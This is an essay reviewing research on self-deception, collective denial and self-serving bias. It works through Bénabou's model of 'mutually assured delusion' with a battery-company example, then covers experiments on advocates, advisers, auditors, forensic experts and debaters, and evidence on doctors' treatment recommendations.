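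Participants were assigned at random to have something to sell or not, and they gave their estimates in private, so selection, prior beliefs and bluffing can't explain the difference. However, the experiments covered only people's opinions of their own performance over a single session, and they can't show whether self-deception evolved for this purpose.

The most comfortable belief isn't always the most useful one for persuading others. Someone who raises money for flood defences is more convincing if she is frightened of floods, even though the fear is unpleasant. An engineer who has to reassure regulators gains from believing that the battery cell is safe, even if she never worried about fires. If her bias comes from a desire for comfort, it should be just as strong when she has nobody to convince, but if it comes from a need to persuade, it should grow when she learns that she will be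 presenting the safety case. Most jobs provide both motives, so the two are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory.

### A model of collective denial

Neither motive explains why a whole company would ignore the same warning. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for a set of symptoms he saw in disastrous policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. The symptoms included pressure on dissenters and an illusion of unanimity. Later researchers criticised his account of those decisions. Bénabou wanted to explain collective denial without assuming people like to conform or are afraid to speak. In his model everyone receives the same news, so nobody has reason to think a calm colleague knows something they don't.

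Imagine that the battery company has many engineers, each of whom decides whether to build her next product around the suspect cell. The laboratory's file is the news. When the news is bad, an engineer can face it, or she can deny it, which means that she explains it away or stops thinking about it until she remembers the news as good. She then presses on with the cell or stops. Some time later she finds out how things went, and her result is

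θ × [α × (1 if she pressed on, 0 if she stopped) + (1 − α) × (share of her colleagues who pressed on)].

The table explains the symbols and gives values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that the news is good | 0.8 |
| θH | Value of the project (θ) after good news | 1 |
| θL | Value of the project (θ) after bad news | −1 |
| α | Share of her result that depends on her own choice | 0.5 |
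| 1 − α | Interdependence: the share that depends on her colleagues' choices | 0.5 |
| c | What it costs her to press on | 0.25 |
| δ | Weight she gives to later results compared with present ones | 1 |
| m | What it costs her to keep up denial | Close to 0 |
| s | Strength of anticipatory utility: how much hope or dread she feels, per unit of expected result, while she waits | Varies |

Bénabou assumes that an engineer with no news would press on and that one who knew the news was bad would stop, so bad news would change her decision. He also assumes that people know their own habits, which limits how far they can fool themselves. An engineer who always faces bad news can trust her memory that the news was good, but one who habitually denies bad news would remember good news either way, so she can conclude only that the news was good with probability q.

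Each engineer's best response to bad news depends on what her colleagues do:

- If everyone else faces it, she does best to face it too, as long as s is no more than (m/δ + c − δαθL) / θH, which is 0.75 in the example.
- If everyone else denies it, she does best to deny it too, as long as s is at least (m/δ + c − δαθL) / (αθL + q(θH − θL)), which is 0.75 / 1.1, or about 0.68.

When s is below 0.68, the engineers all face the news, and when it is above 0.75, they all deny it. In between, the same people with the same file could all face it or all deny it, and both outcomes are stable because nobody would gain by changing her mind alone. The next table shows what an engineer with an s of 0.7 gets after bad news arrives, counting feelings as well as results.

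| | She faces the news | She denies the news |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues face it | 0 | −0.05 |
| Her colleagues deny it | −0.85 | −0.83 |

In the top row, an engineer who accepts the news stops, and nothing further happens to her. If she denied it, she would lose 0.25 by pressing on and another 0.5 through her own mistake. The false hope she enjoyed in the meantime would be worth 0.7, slightly less than the 0.75 she lost.

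In the bottom row, her colleagues' mistakes lower her payoff by 0.5 whatever she does. If she faces the news, dreading that loss during the wait lowers it by another 0.35. If she joins in the denial, she loses 1 in the end (including that 0.5) and another 0.25 by pressing on, but gains 0.42 from hope. She has less hope than before because, as a habitual denier, she only half trusts it. Leaving hope and dread aside, facing the news still makes her 0.75 better off, exactly as in the top row. But giving up the hope and taking on the dread makes her 0.77 worse off. So everyone denies the news and gets −0.83, when they could all have faced it and got 0.

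Both outcomes can be stable only when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

The right-hand side is the damage her colleagues' denial does to her, which she will dread if she faces the news. The left-hand side is the comfort that habitual deniers lose because they can't fully trust good news. In the example, the two sides are 0.4 and 0.5.

If the engineer worked alone, so that her result depended only on her own choice (α = 1), she would stay fully realistic up to an s of 1.25. With an s of 1, she would therefore always face bad news when working alone, but in the company she and all her colleagues would always deny it. Bénabou proves in an appendix that such cases exist. If he is right, a company can be in denial even though none of its staff would deceive themselves if they worked alone.

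Denial also harms the company when the news is good, because engineers who are used to ignoring warnings can't fully enjoy reassurance. With an s of 0.7, good news is worth 1.17 to an engineer in the company that denies bad news and 1.45 to one in the company that faces it. Averaged over good and bad news, the figures are about 0.77 and 1.16. The gap would be smaller if people did not realise that they were prone to denial, and for some values denial could then even be beneficial.

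### Why denial spreads, and when it fades

In this model, denial spreads when people in denial harm their colleagues. An engineer who sees the others press on with a faulty cell has more to dread than what she read in the file, so she has more reason to deny the problem herself. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion", and it can happen without her copying anyone or trusting their judgement.

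The effect reverses when her colleagues' optimism helps the engineer. Suppose that pressing on were still mildly useful after bad news, with θL at 0.2 instead of −1. If she faced the news, she could then look forward to gaining 0.1 from her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm. Greater denial among her colleagues would therefore make the news easier for her to accept and reduce her need to deny it. Bénabou's example is a bank that issues ordinary mortgages, which remain profitable in a mild recession, rather than one that has bet heavily on a risky strategy.

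In these milder cases, collective optimism can leave everyone better off, because it gets people to make efforts that help the group but wouldn't be worth it for them individually. Bénabou calls this group morale. He thinks it helps explain why a can-do attitude is valuable when a company is starting up and dangerous once the company has grown and has more to lose.

Denial becomes more likely as people depend more on each other. If α drops from 0.5 to 0.45 in the example, the range in which both outcomes are stable falls from 0.68–0.75 to about 0.61–0.70. Colleagues with an s of 0.72, who could previously have faced the news together, now end up in denial. In practice, people depend on their colleagues' decisions when they can't easily leave, for example because their skills, pension or reputation would be worth much less elsewhere. Janis also found groupthink in close-knit groups.

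Bénabou gives two examples of employees who held on to shares in their own company until it collapsed. Employees of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. He writes that they could have moved that money at nearly any point, but most never did. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, which collapsed in 2008, employees held 30% of the shares until the last day and lost that money along with their jobs.

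These figures, and the houses that managers in the mortgage business bought for themselves at the peak of the bubble, count against the idea that everyone privately knew the truth and kept quiet. But the figures don't show that denial spread from one employee to another, because many people never change how their pension is invested. Enron had also published fraudulent accounts, so employees who believed them had no bad news to deny.

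Past investment matters too. In a version of the model for asset markets, Bénabou finds that the more of an asset a person holds, the stronger her reason to deny bad news about it, because accepting the news means writing off what she has. He points out that skills useful in only one industry have the same effect. The engineer has ten years' worth of such skills. Bénabou suggests that regulators can also come to believe in a boom, because once they have let it go so far that it can only end badly, their reputations depend on its not ending.

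Bénabou therefore expects collective denial mainly in organisations whose members can't easily get out, and which work on new and complex technologies with a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster. AI companies arguably fit that description as well as investment banks do.

### From leaders to staff

So far the engineers have all affected each other equally, but people in most companies don't. If the chief executive ignores the file and builds a second factory for the cell, the engineer may lose her job, whereas the chief executive loses very little if the engineer ignores it and works harder on the cell than is worthwhile. In the model, people respond most to denial in whoever can hurt them most. When the imbalance is large enough, staff follow their leader into denial or realism, and they affect the leader's view only when both sides are partly in denial.

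Employees may agree with the boss for more familiar reasons, such as fearing for their jobs, wanting to impress him or thinking he knows more than they do. Bénabou's engineer would join the chief executive in denial even if he never punished anyone and she had no respect for his judgement, because his denial has made the truth about her future worse. The model is hard to test by observation because all these reasons lead to the same agreement.

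Suppose one engineer worries less than the others and keeps bringing up the file. If her colleagues have already committed their products to the cell, she can only spoil their mood, so they refuse to listen and may try to silence her. Yet before any news arrived, they would have wanted to protect people like her, because everyone does better on average in a company where people hear bad news. Bénabou suggests this is one reason organisations set up protections for whistleblowers that their members later resent.

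Experiments confirm that people sometimes avoid those who bring them unwelcome information. *The Social Construction of Ignorance* reports a study that paired decision makers with partners who knew whether the decision would harm someone else. The informed partners suppressed almost 30% of the inconvenient information, and about a third of the decision makers avoided partners who passed it on. These decision makers were protecting their freedom to act selfishly, though, which is slightly different from protecting their hopes.

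### Can worse news make denial worse?

In Bénabou's model, bad enough news often brings people to face reality, because pressing on does them more harm as the news gets worse. But if their colleagues are in denial, worse news also increases the damage those colleagues do, and so the dread felt by anyone who faces it. This dread can outweigh the reason to face the news when people depend closely on each other or were very confident beforehand. A group that had faced moderately bad news might then go into denial as the news got worse.

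The conditions for this are demanding, and the worked example doesn't meet them. If θL falls from −1 to −1.2, collective denial needs an s of at least 0.73 instead of 0.68, so engineers with an s of 0.7 would no longer be in denial. Worse news makes denial more attractive only to people whose s is above δα / (q − α), which is about 1.67 here, and they would already have been in denial when θL was −1.

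Given Bénabou's other assumptions, the same is true whenever m is close to zero. So in a realistic group, worse news can make denial possible only if denial takes effort to keep up, for instance because people have to destroy evidence or avoid certain colleagues. The milder news may not have been worth that effort.

### Has anyone tested it?

Bénabou's model doesn't require engineers to understand why their colleagues press on. In an appendix, he gets similar results when people simply respond to what the others did last time. He also shows that denial spreads more easily if pressing on pays better when others do it too, and less easily if it pays worse, as when several firms flood the same market. But the model does require people to care how they feel while they wait, to have some ability to ignore what they have seen, and to realise that their colleagues' mistakes will hurt them.

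It also depends on s, which nobody can observe directly, so the model would fit almost any case of collective denial if one could choose s afterwards. A proper test would change something else and see whether people respond as predicted. For example, if s is 0.7 and the other values stay the same, everyone should deny the news when pressing on costs less than 0.20 and face it when the cost is above 0.27. Between those values, both outcomes are stable.

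When Bénabou published the model, he knew of no formal study of motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market. His examples came from case studies and official investigations of disasters, in which hindsight can make the warnings look clearer than they were.

The closest test since then is an experiment in *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025). It is based on another version of the model, in which people choose whether to learn the news instead of denying it afterwards. Bénabou had predicted that ignorance would spread in much the same way as denial if one person's ignorance put others at risk.

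Participants learned that the experiment might end with a series of distressing screams. Each could find out straight away whether the screams were coming, or wait and see. The more members of a group chose to find out, the quieter any screams would be for the whole group, so anyone who avoided the news made any screams louder for the others. The experimenters told some groups that 80% of an earlier group had avoided the news, and told the rest that 20% had. In the first case 33% avoided the news, and in the second 24% did.

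Participants also predicted how they would feel on learning the news. Those who had heard that many people avoided it expected bad news to feel worse, but expected good news to feel the same. This supports Bénabou's explanation over simple conformity, because someone who only wanted to do what others did would have had no reason to expect only bad news to feel different.

Individuals varied a lot around this average, however. When Sonderegger and colleagues asked participants what they would do if more or fewer of their group avoided the news, only about 40% changed their choice. Half of those were followers, who avoided the news when more of the others did, and the other half did the opposite. About 42% always wanted to know, and just under 9% never did. In simulations, groups made up mostly of followers could get stuck with nobody learning the news, and adding a few people who never wanted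 to know made this much more likely. But only about a fifth of participants were followers, so a group made up mostly of them would be unusual, though perhaps a company could create one through how it recruits. The results come from a working paper about unpleasant noises, and nobody seems to have run a similar test of whether people deny news they have already heard.

*Self-Serving Biases in Beliefs about Collective Outcomes* (Kogan, Schneider and Weber, 2021) tested one of the model's premises, that people are biased about their group's prospects as well as their own. Teams of six competed against another team at solving puzzles for a prize, then received a hint about whether they had won. The hint was right two times out of three. Participants were overconfident about their team and learned less from hints that they had lost than from hints that they had won. People in another condition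 showed similar biases about their individual performance.

Some teams could also trade an asset among themselves that paid out only if their team had won. Trading did not appear to correct the bias, even though a realist could make money from the optimists. If anything, participants who traded responded less to bad hints than those who did not. But all of them had money and pride at stake, so it is unclear which was responsible for the bias. Kogan and colleagues also did not test whether one person's optimism made others more optimistic.

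Groups can also become overconfident without anyone dreading the truth. Suvorov, van de Ven and Villeval (2024), in *Selective Information Sharing and Group Delusion*, found that people told their team-mates about good results more often than bad ones. The team-mates didn't allow enough for the bad results they hadn't heard about, and the teams became too confident. Seybert and Bloomfield (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, found a similar effect among traders in a laboratory, who bet more heavily on what they hoped for. Other traders took those bets as a sign that the people making them knew something.

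In both of these experiments, people went wrong because they lacked information or misread it. To show the kind of denial Bénabou describes, researchers would have to find people who had the bad news and ignored it. He cites confidential warnings that reached the person in charge and had no effect, including an Enron vice-president's memo to the company's chief executive, Kenneth Lay. If fear of speaking up had been the only problem, Lay should have welcomed a private warning. But he may have ignored the memo because he already knew what was in it. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2006, though a judge vacated the verdict after he died.

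## Does being paid by one side change what people believe, or only what they say?

Experimenters have randomly assigned people to sides in lawsuits, company sales, criminal cases and debates. Because the assignment is random, neither selection nor prior beliefs can easily explain why the two sides end up disagreeing.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this with a lawsuit. They gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew that they had the same material and that a Texas judge had read it and decided what to award. Before bargaining over a settlement, each wrote down what they thought would be fair and what they thought the judge had awarded. In a 1993 experiment with 160 participants,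 those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver did, and considered a settlement $17,710 higher to be fair.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same researchers told some participants which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compiles results from earlier experiments, reports that knowing beforehand widened the gap between the two sides' predictions by $25,491. Pairs who knew beforehand also settled less often. Everyone knew their side by the time they bargained, so the full effect depended on having a stake while reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating the information selectively.

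The experimenters paid for accurate predictions, so a participant who knowingly exaggerated was giving up money. The effect is probably smaller than it first appeared, though. In the original experiment, the two groups' predictions differed by 0.93 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. The difference was 0.39 when Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. The difference in views of fairness fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

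Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 American law students to represent one side of a simulated injury case. They note that earlier research found both law students and lawyers overconfident, and self-serving in their judgments of fairness, when they represent a client.

### Advisers on commission

Advisers' beliefs, too, can depend on when they learn about an incentive. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues had people advise a client on two investments, with a commission for recommending one of them. Some advisers examined the investments before learning which one paid the commission, and others learned about the commission first. Among 900 online workers, those who learned about the commission first were about 34 percentage points more likely to think the client would prefer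 the investment that paid it.

An adviser who judges one investment worse before learning that it carries a commission has to go against her own opinion to earn the money. If she knows about the commission first, she can form an opinion that lets her take it with a clear conscience. However, the researchers did not pay advisers for accurate answers to the question about the client's preference, so some may have been defending the advice they had given.

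Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche avoided this problem in 2017 by asking advisers to choose a product for themselves. In their laboratory game with 99 participants, advisers who had been able to earn a commission on a product were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it with their own money. An adviser who had only pretended to the client to favour the product had no reason to buy it. The purchase may still partly reflect a wish to appear consistent, because the experimenters could see both the advice and the choice.

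### Paying advocates for an honest valuation

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can argue for one side and then set that role aside when they are paid to be impartial. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a company. Each agent advised their buyer or seller on the company's value, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

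In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages fall outside the range that earned the bonus. In their public advice, the sellers' agents said a buyer should pay at most $20.0 million, and the buyers' agents said $12.6 million. The two sides were $7.4 million apart in public and $7.8 million apart in private. If the agents had been exaggerating for their principals, the gap should have been smaller in private, where the bonus gave them a reason to stop.

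The agents were partly aware of their bias. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated how far their role had biased their private valuations at 4.6 on average. But when asked for a dollar figure, the buyers' agents estimated that the bias had lowered their valuations by only $0.13 million, although those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. That gap is a rough measure of bias, because amateurs could misjudge a company without taking sides. But lack of skill alone would not explain why the agents erred in opposite directions depending on whom they worked for.

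The way agents were paid made little difference to how far their private valuations leaned towards their principal. Some received a flat $9, some earned more when their principal got a better price, and some hoped their principal would reward them with future business. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Even agents on a flat fee were biased, so having a client may matter more than the terms of the contract. But the experiment had only 56 agents, split across six combinations of side and payment with about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment.

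In their next experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent the flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their principals. Private valuations averaged $16.5 million among the sellers' agents and $11.3 million among the buyers' agents. Agents who had chatted with their principals about home towns and hobbies were no more biased than agents who had only passed them paperwork. Agents who never met their principals were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. When given the option, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', although only 25% of all valuations were that close.

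### Auditors and forensic experts

A flat fee and an afternoon's acquaintance are enough to bias amateurs, but professionals have training and ethical codes that are supposed to protect their judgement. Moore and colleagues tested 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five descriptions of difficult accounting problems. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the second. They also valued the companies' accounts somewhat more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

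These auditors were unusually wary. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Less wary auditors might have shown a larger effect. But nobody had actually hired them for these cases or paid them for accuracy, so they may have been answering as they thought an auditor in that position would. The study also had no group without a client, and the accounting rules gave no clear answer in these cases, so the auditors working for the investor may have been too strict.

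Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), gave professionals something closer to a real client. In American courts, psychologists and psychiatrists often testify about how likely an offender is to reoffend, and experts for the prosecution tend to judge the risk to be higher than experts for the defence do. This difference alone is poor evidence of bias, because lawyers look for experts they already think will support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, and that selection could account for all of it.

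The researchers therefore paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders, from the same files, on two standard instruments for assessing risk. They deceived some of the experts into believing they were working for the prosecution, and the others into believing they were working for the defence. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, and the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

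This shift in an expert's judgement towards the side that hired them is called the allegiance effect. Murrie and colleagues say they found it only "among some" experts, since other experts' scores showed no sign of which side they thought they were working for. Murrie said he and Boccaccini were surprised by how easy the effect was to find, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

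The experiment rules out selection, but it doesn't show whether the experts believed their own scores. They were working for a supposed client and earned nothing extra for being right, so an expert could have knowingly shaded a score in the hope of more work. Most of them probably didn't see themselves as doing this. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores after the study so they could compare themselves with the others, and the participants still did not see themselves as biased. The forensic psychologist Randy Otto told the magazine that experts in his field tend to admit that there is a problem, "but it's not a problem for me". However, an expert who had shaded the scores on purpose might also deny being biased.

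### Debaters who draw a side

Competitive debaters are also practised at arguing for a side, and their tournaments already assign the sides at random. In a 2022 study in the American Economic Review, Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Teams learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up, and then answered questions just before the debate began.

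One debate was on a motion to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, where people can cross borders without checks. A high percentage would help the team supporting the motion. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, where the results didn't depend on their own skill. The researchers paid them for accuracy on both kinds of question.

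Before the tournaments, debaters who would later support or oppose a motion gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those supporting it put the chance that a fact favouring the motion was true about 7 percentage points higher than those opposing it did. They also thought their side was about 6 points more likely to win in the other rooms. Both effects are roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. On questions of fact, the side debaters were preparing to argue shifted their answers more than their own politics did (4.6 points).

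An hour of argument hardly changed this, even though the debaters could name more of their opponents' arguments afterwards. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked about the same facts again on the second day, after the debaters had gone on to argue at least one unrelated motion. About 80% of the effect found after the debates remained.

The effect on factual questions was only about half as large for debaters with more than the median experience as for the others, but they were just as biased about which side would win in other debates. The judges at the online tournaments, most of whom would have been debaters themselves, predicted that bias almost exactly, so people in debating apparently know about it and have it anyway. When the debaters divided money between charities, their third task, having a side made little difference before the debate. This could mean 15 minutes is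 enough to change what people think is true but not what they care about. But this was the last and most complicated question, and the debaters online may have rushed it.

### What payment for accuracy can show

At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the bias in factual beliefs, and it reduced the bias about which side would win by an amount that could have been due to chance. But the extra money gave the debaters very little reason to be more accurate, so these results don't show that money cannot correct this kind of bias.

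If a debater reports a probability of *p* that a statement is true, her chance of winning the prize is

1 − (R − p)²,

where R is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. The formula rewards honesty, because her average chance of winning is highest when she reports the probability she really believes. But if an unbiased reading of the evidence would give a probability of *q*, reporting *p* instead lowers her chance of winning by only (p − q)². Suppose she should say 50% and her side moves her to 54%, about half of the gap between the two teams. Her chance of winning drops by 0.04² = 0.0016. That is worth less than one cent when the prize is €5, and eight cents when it is €50.

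Some debaters' answers were further off than that. Schwardmann and colleagues compared the debaters with the judges, who answered the same questions without having a side, and estimated that the debaters' bias cost them €0.19 with the small prize and €2 with the large one. Some of that difference may be due to the judges' greater knowledge. But a debater could favour her side and lose almost no money, so the payments alone don't prove that the debaters believed what they wrote. The debaters' answers on the second day are better evidence, because by then they no longer had that side to defend.

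Paying people to be accurate may also fail to reduce bias because trying harder doesn't help. Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), a set of five experiments with 1,714 participants. They showed people patterns to identify and paid them for correct answers. Certain patterns meant that the participant might receive an electric shock or lose money. People were worse at recognising these patterns, and the bias was stronger when the patterns were hard to make out. Larger payments for accuracy reduced the bias only in tasks where more effort made the pattern clearer.

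The debaters were in a similar position to the people for whom more money didn't help. They had no way to look up a poll result, so an extra €45 could not have helped them find out much. An engineer offered a bonus for accurately forecasting battery fires could order more tests. Payment is therefore more likely to help in her case, provided she puts the effort into tests rather than into finding better arguments for the forecast she already has.

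Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking when participants stood to gain money instead of losing it. That may help explain why Barron found that people gave equal weight to good and bad news about their winnings. It also suggests that someone who fears losing a job is more likely to be biased than someone who hopes for a bonus.

### Changed beliefs and changed statements

The table leaves out the study by Engelmann and colleagues, whose participants had no side to represent. The last column gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations. For Moore and colleagues, this is calculated from their published averages and standard deviations.

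| Experiment | Participants | What they had to lose by a biased answer | Difference | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues (1995) | Laboratory bargainers (N = 94) | Payment for accuracy | $25,491 in the gap between predictions of the award | 0.93; 0.39 in the replication |
| Gneezy and colleagues | 900 online workers | Nothing | About 34 points in beliefs about the client | 1.52 |
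| Chen and Gesche | 99 laboratory participants | Their own money | 17 points in choosing the product | 1.15 |
| Moore and colleagues, agents | 56 members of the public | $3 | $7.8 million in private valuations | 1.22 |
| Moore and colleagues, auditors | 139 auditors | Nothing | 8 points in approvals | 0.37 |
| Murrie and colleagues | 108 forensic experts | Nothing | Higher or lower risk scores | Up to 0.85 |
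| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 debaters | Part of a prize of €5 to €50 | 7 points in factual beliefs | 0.26 |

The effect sizes are less comparable than they look. The figure of 1.52 for Gneezy and colleagues implies a standard deviation of only about 0.22, and answers to a yes-or-no question vary that little only when about 95% of people agree. A shift of 34 percentage points is large, but on a question that had divided people evenly, it would have given an effect size less than half as big.

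The experiments on auditors and forensic experts show that having a client changes the judgement they report. We don't know whether it also changes what they believe, because no experiment paid them to give a second, accurate judgement in private. The experiments on bargainers, agents, debaters and advisers who bought the product themselves can separate belief from statement, and they give much better evidence that beliefs change. But most of them used students and members of the public, so it is less clear whether the same happens to professionals.

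Even a sincere change of belief need not come from wanting a particular outcome. Moore and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that an agent who has spent half an hour thinking about why a company is worth a lot will remember those reasons most easily when she has to value it honestly. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters had thought of more arguments for their own side than for the other, and that this accounted for part of the bias. That part would come from failing to allow for one-sided preparation, a mistake a person could make without caring who won.

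But one-sided preparation can't explain why Engelmann's participants misread patterns that threatened them with a shock, since they had nobody to argue for. It also doesn't easily explain why people in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment became overconfident about a test merely because they expected to boast about it later. Both processes probably operate in most jobs. If the battery company asks the engineer to write the case for the cell's safety, writing it may be enough to convince her, and a colleague who owned as many shares but worked on packaging would be less affected.

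### From an afternoon to a career

The effects are probably smaller at work than in a laboratory. The average effect among the debaters was only about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies with which Schwardmann and colleagues compared it. They suspect that journals prefer to publish large effects, and that laboratory researchers choose subjects that leave plenty of room for bias. The subject clearly matters, because the effect on the debaters' factual beliefs was more than three times its average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. People also tend to know more about their own work than laboratory participants know about an invented company, which leaves them less room to believe whatever suits them.

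However, an employee may argue for the same side for twenty years, while a debater changes sides several times in a weekend. During the debates, the influence of debaters' own politics on their answers faded, but the influence of their assigned side did not. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing for their side, which a job can require every week. An employee also has more to lose than the debaters did, and most of her colleagues are on the same side.

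No one has randomly assigned people to careers, but some squatters near Buenos Aires received land titles in a way that was close to random. In *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), Rafael Di Tella and colleagues studied families who had occupied neighbouring plots of land. The government offered to buy the land from its legal owners and give it to the families. Some owners accepted and others went to court, so some families got titles and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Years later, the families with titles held views more favourable to the free market. Schwardmann and colleagues regard this as suggestive of motivated reasoning. However, the families with titles had also spent those years as property owners, and may have learned something from the experience that the others could not.

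Evidence from real jobs usually lacks even that much randomness. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a self-serving bias about fairness in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but people presumably join a union or a school board partly because of what they already think. David Huffman and colleagues found that managers who got regular feedback on their performance remembered it as better than it had been, and stayed overconfident as a result, even though regular feedback is often supposed to cure such a bias.

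The experiments therefore support the claim that taking a side can change a person's honest opinion, but they are a poor guide to how much a long career would change it. A shift like the debaters' would matter mainly in close cases. If the engineer's company recalls a product whenever she puts the chance of a faulty cell above 50%, a 7-point drop from 55% to 48% would prevent a recall, but the same drop from 90% would not.

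## What happened in professions whose livelihood was at stake?

Doctors, central bankers, mortgage traders, oil executives and biologists have had to judge questions whose answers could make them lose patients, promotion or a line of work. Studies of what they concluded involve the real careers and large sums of money that the experiments lacked. But these people were not randomly assigned to their professions, so selection and prior beliefs could again explain their conclusions.

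### Doctors and their own treatments

A man whose prostate cancer has not spread can have surgery from a urologist, have radiotherapy from a radiation oncologist, or wait while doctors watch the tumour. If one treatment proved clearly better, the specialists who provide the other would lose patients, and both specialties would lose patients if most men could safely wait. Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists* estimated that about 180,400 American men would be diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2000, most of them before it had spread.

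Fowler and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists*, report a postal survey of 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists. For men with a moderately aggressive tumour and a life expectancy of more than ten years, 93% of the urologists made surgery their first choice, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy equally good. For most kinds of tumour, each group was more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other's. Yet the two groups reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so neither seems to have exaggerated the dangers of the other's treatment.

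The survey asked both groups about the same kinds of patient, so the gap can't be because they had different patients in mind. The gap also appears in clinics, where only 33 of 108 men who received recommendations from both kinds of specialist got matching advice. Research on older Americans insured by Medicare, the public scheme, suggested that specialists' preferences may be affecting the treatment men receive (Medical Xpress, 2010).

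Money could explain why doctors favour their own treatment, but so could selection, since a student who believes in surgery is more likely to become a surgeon. Experience could too. A urologist sees many of his own patients recover, while a radiation oncologist also treats men whose cancer came back after an operation, so both could favour their own treatment even on a fixed salary. To isolate the effect of livelihood, researchers would have to follow doctors from medical school onwards, or compare surgeons who earn more by operating with surgeons who don't.

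Comparing the two specialties also can't reveal a bias they share, such as a tendency to underrate waiting, which would have lost them both patients. Neither group favoured waiting, except for some men with the least dangerous tumours and less than ten years to live. Researchers on the British ProtecT trial later assigned 1,643 men at random to surgery, radiotherapy or close monitoring. In 2023 they reported that about 3% had died of prostate cancer after 15 years, with little difference between the groups, although the cancer had spread in about twice as many of the monitored men. The doctors surveyed in 1998 didn't have this evidence, though, and monitoring in the trial was more active than the waiting they had in mind.

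Radiologists read mammograms for a living, so the conclusion that healthy women in their forties gain too little from routine screening threatens them. Norris and colleagues (2012), in *Author’s specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, examined 12 guidelines on this question, written by 178 doctors. The odds that a panel recommended routine screening were about six times higher if it included a radiologist. But with so few guidelines, the 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.57 to infinity, so the data are also compatible with radiologists making no difference. The result was clearer for family doctors and others in primary care, who made up 38% of the members of panels that recommended routine screening and 90% of the members of panels that did not.

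Whoever appoints a panel may choose members whose views are already known, so these figures don't show that being a radiologist changes anyone's mind. Payments from companies don't seem to explain the split. Yee's *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* describes research led by Tyler Combs, which found that financial conflicts were equally rare among authors on both sides. But conflict-of-interest disclosures don't usually cover a radiologist's ordinary income from reading scans.

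Radiologists probably believe their own advice on mammograms. AuntMinnie's *When it comes to mammo, rads practice what they preach* reports on a 2015 study by Jiyon Lee and colleagues that examined whether radiologists follow that advice themselves. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent government panel, advised against routine screening for women in their forties, and radiologists largely ignored it. They may have been partly right, since in 2024 the task force changed its advice and recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40.

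### Central bankers judging their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks tried to revive their economies through quantitative easing (QE), creating money to buy bonds and so push down long-term interest rates. Economists disagree about how well it worked, and many of those who study the question work for these banks. If QE did little, the banks spent enormous sums for a poor return.

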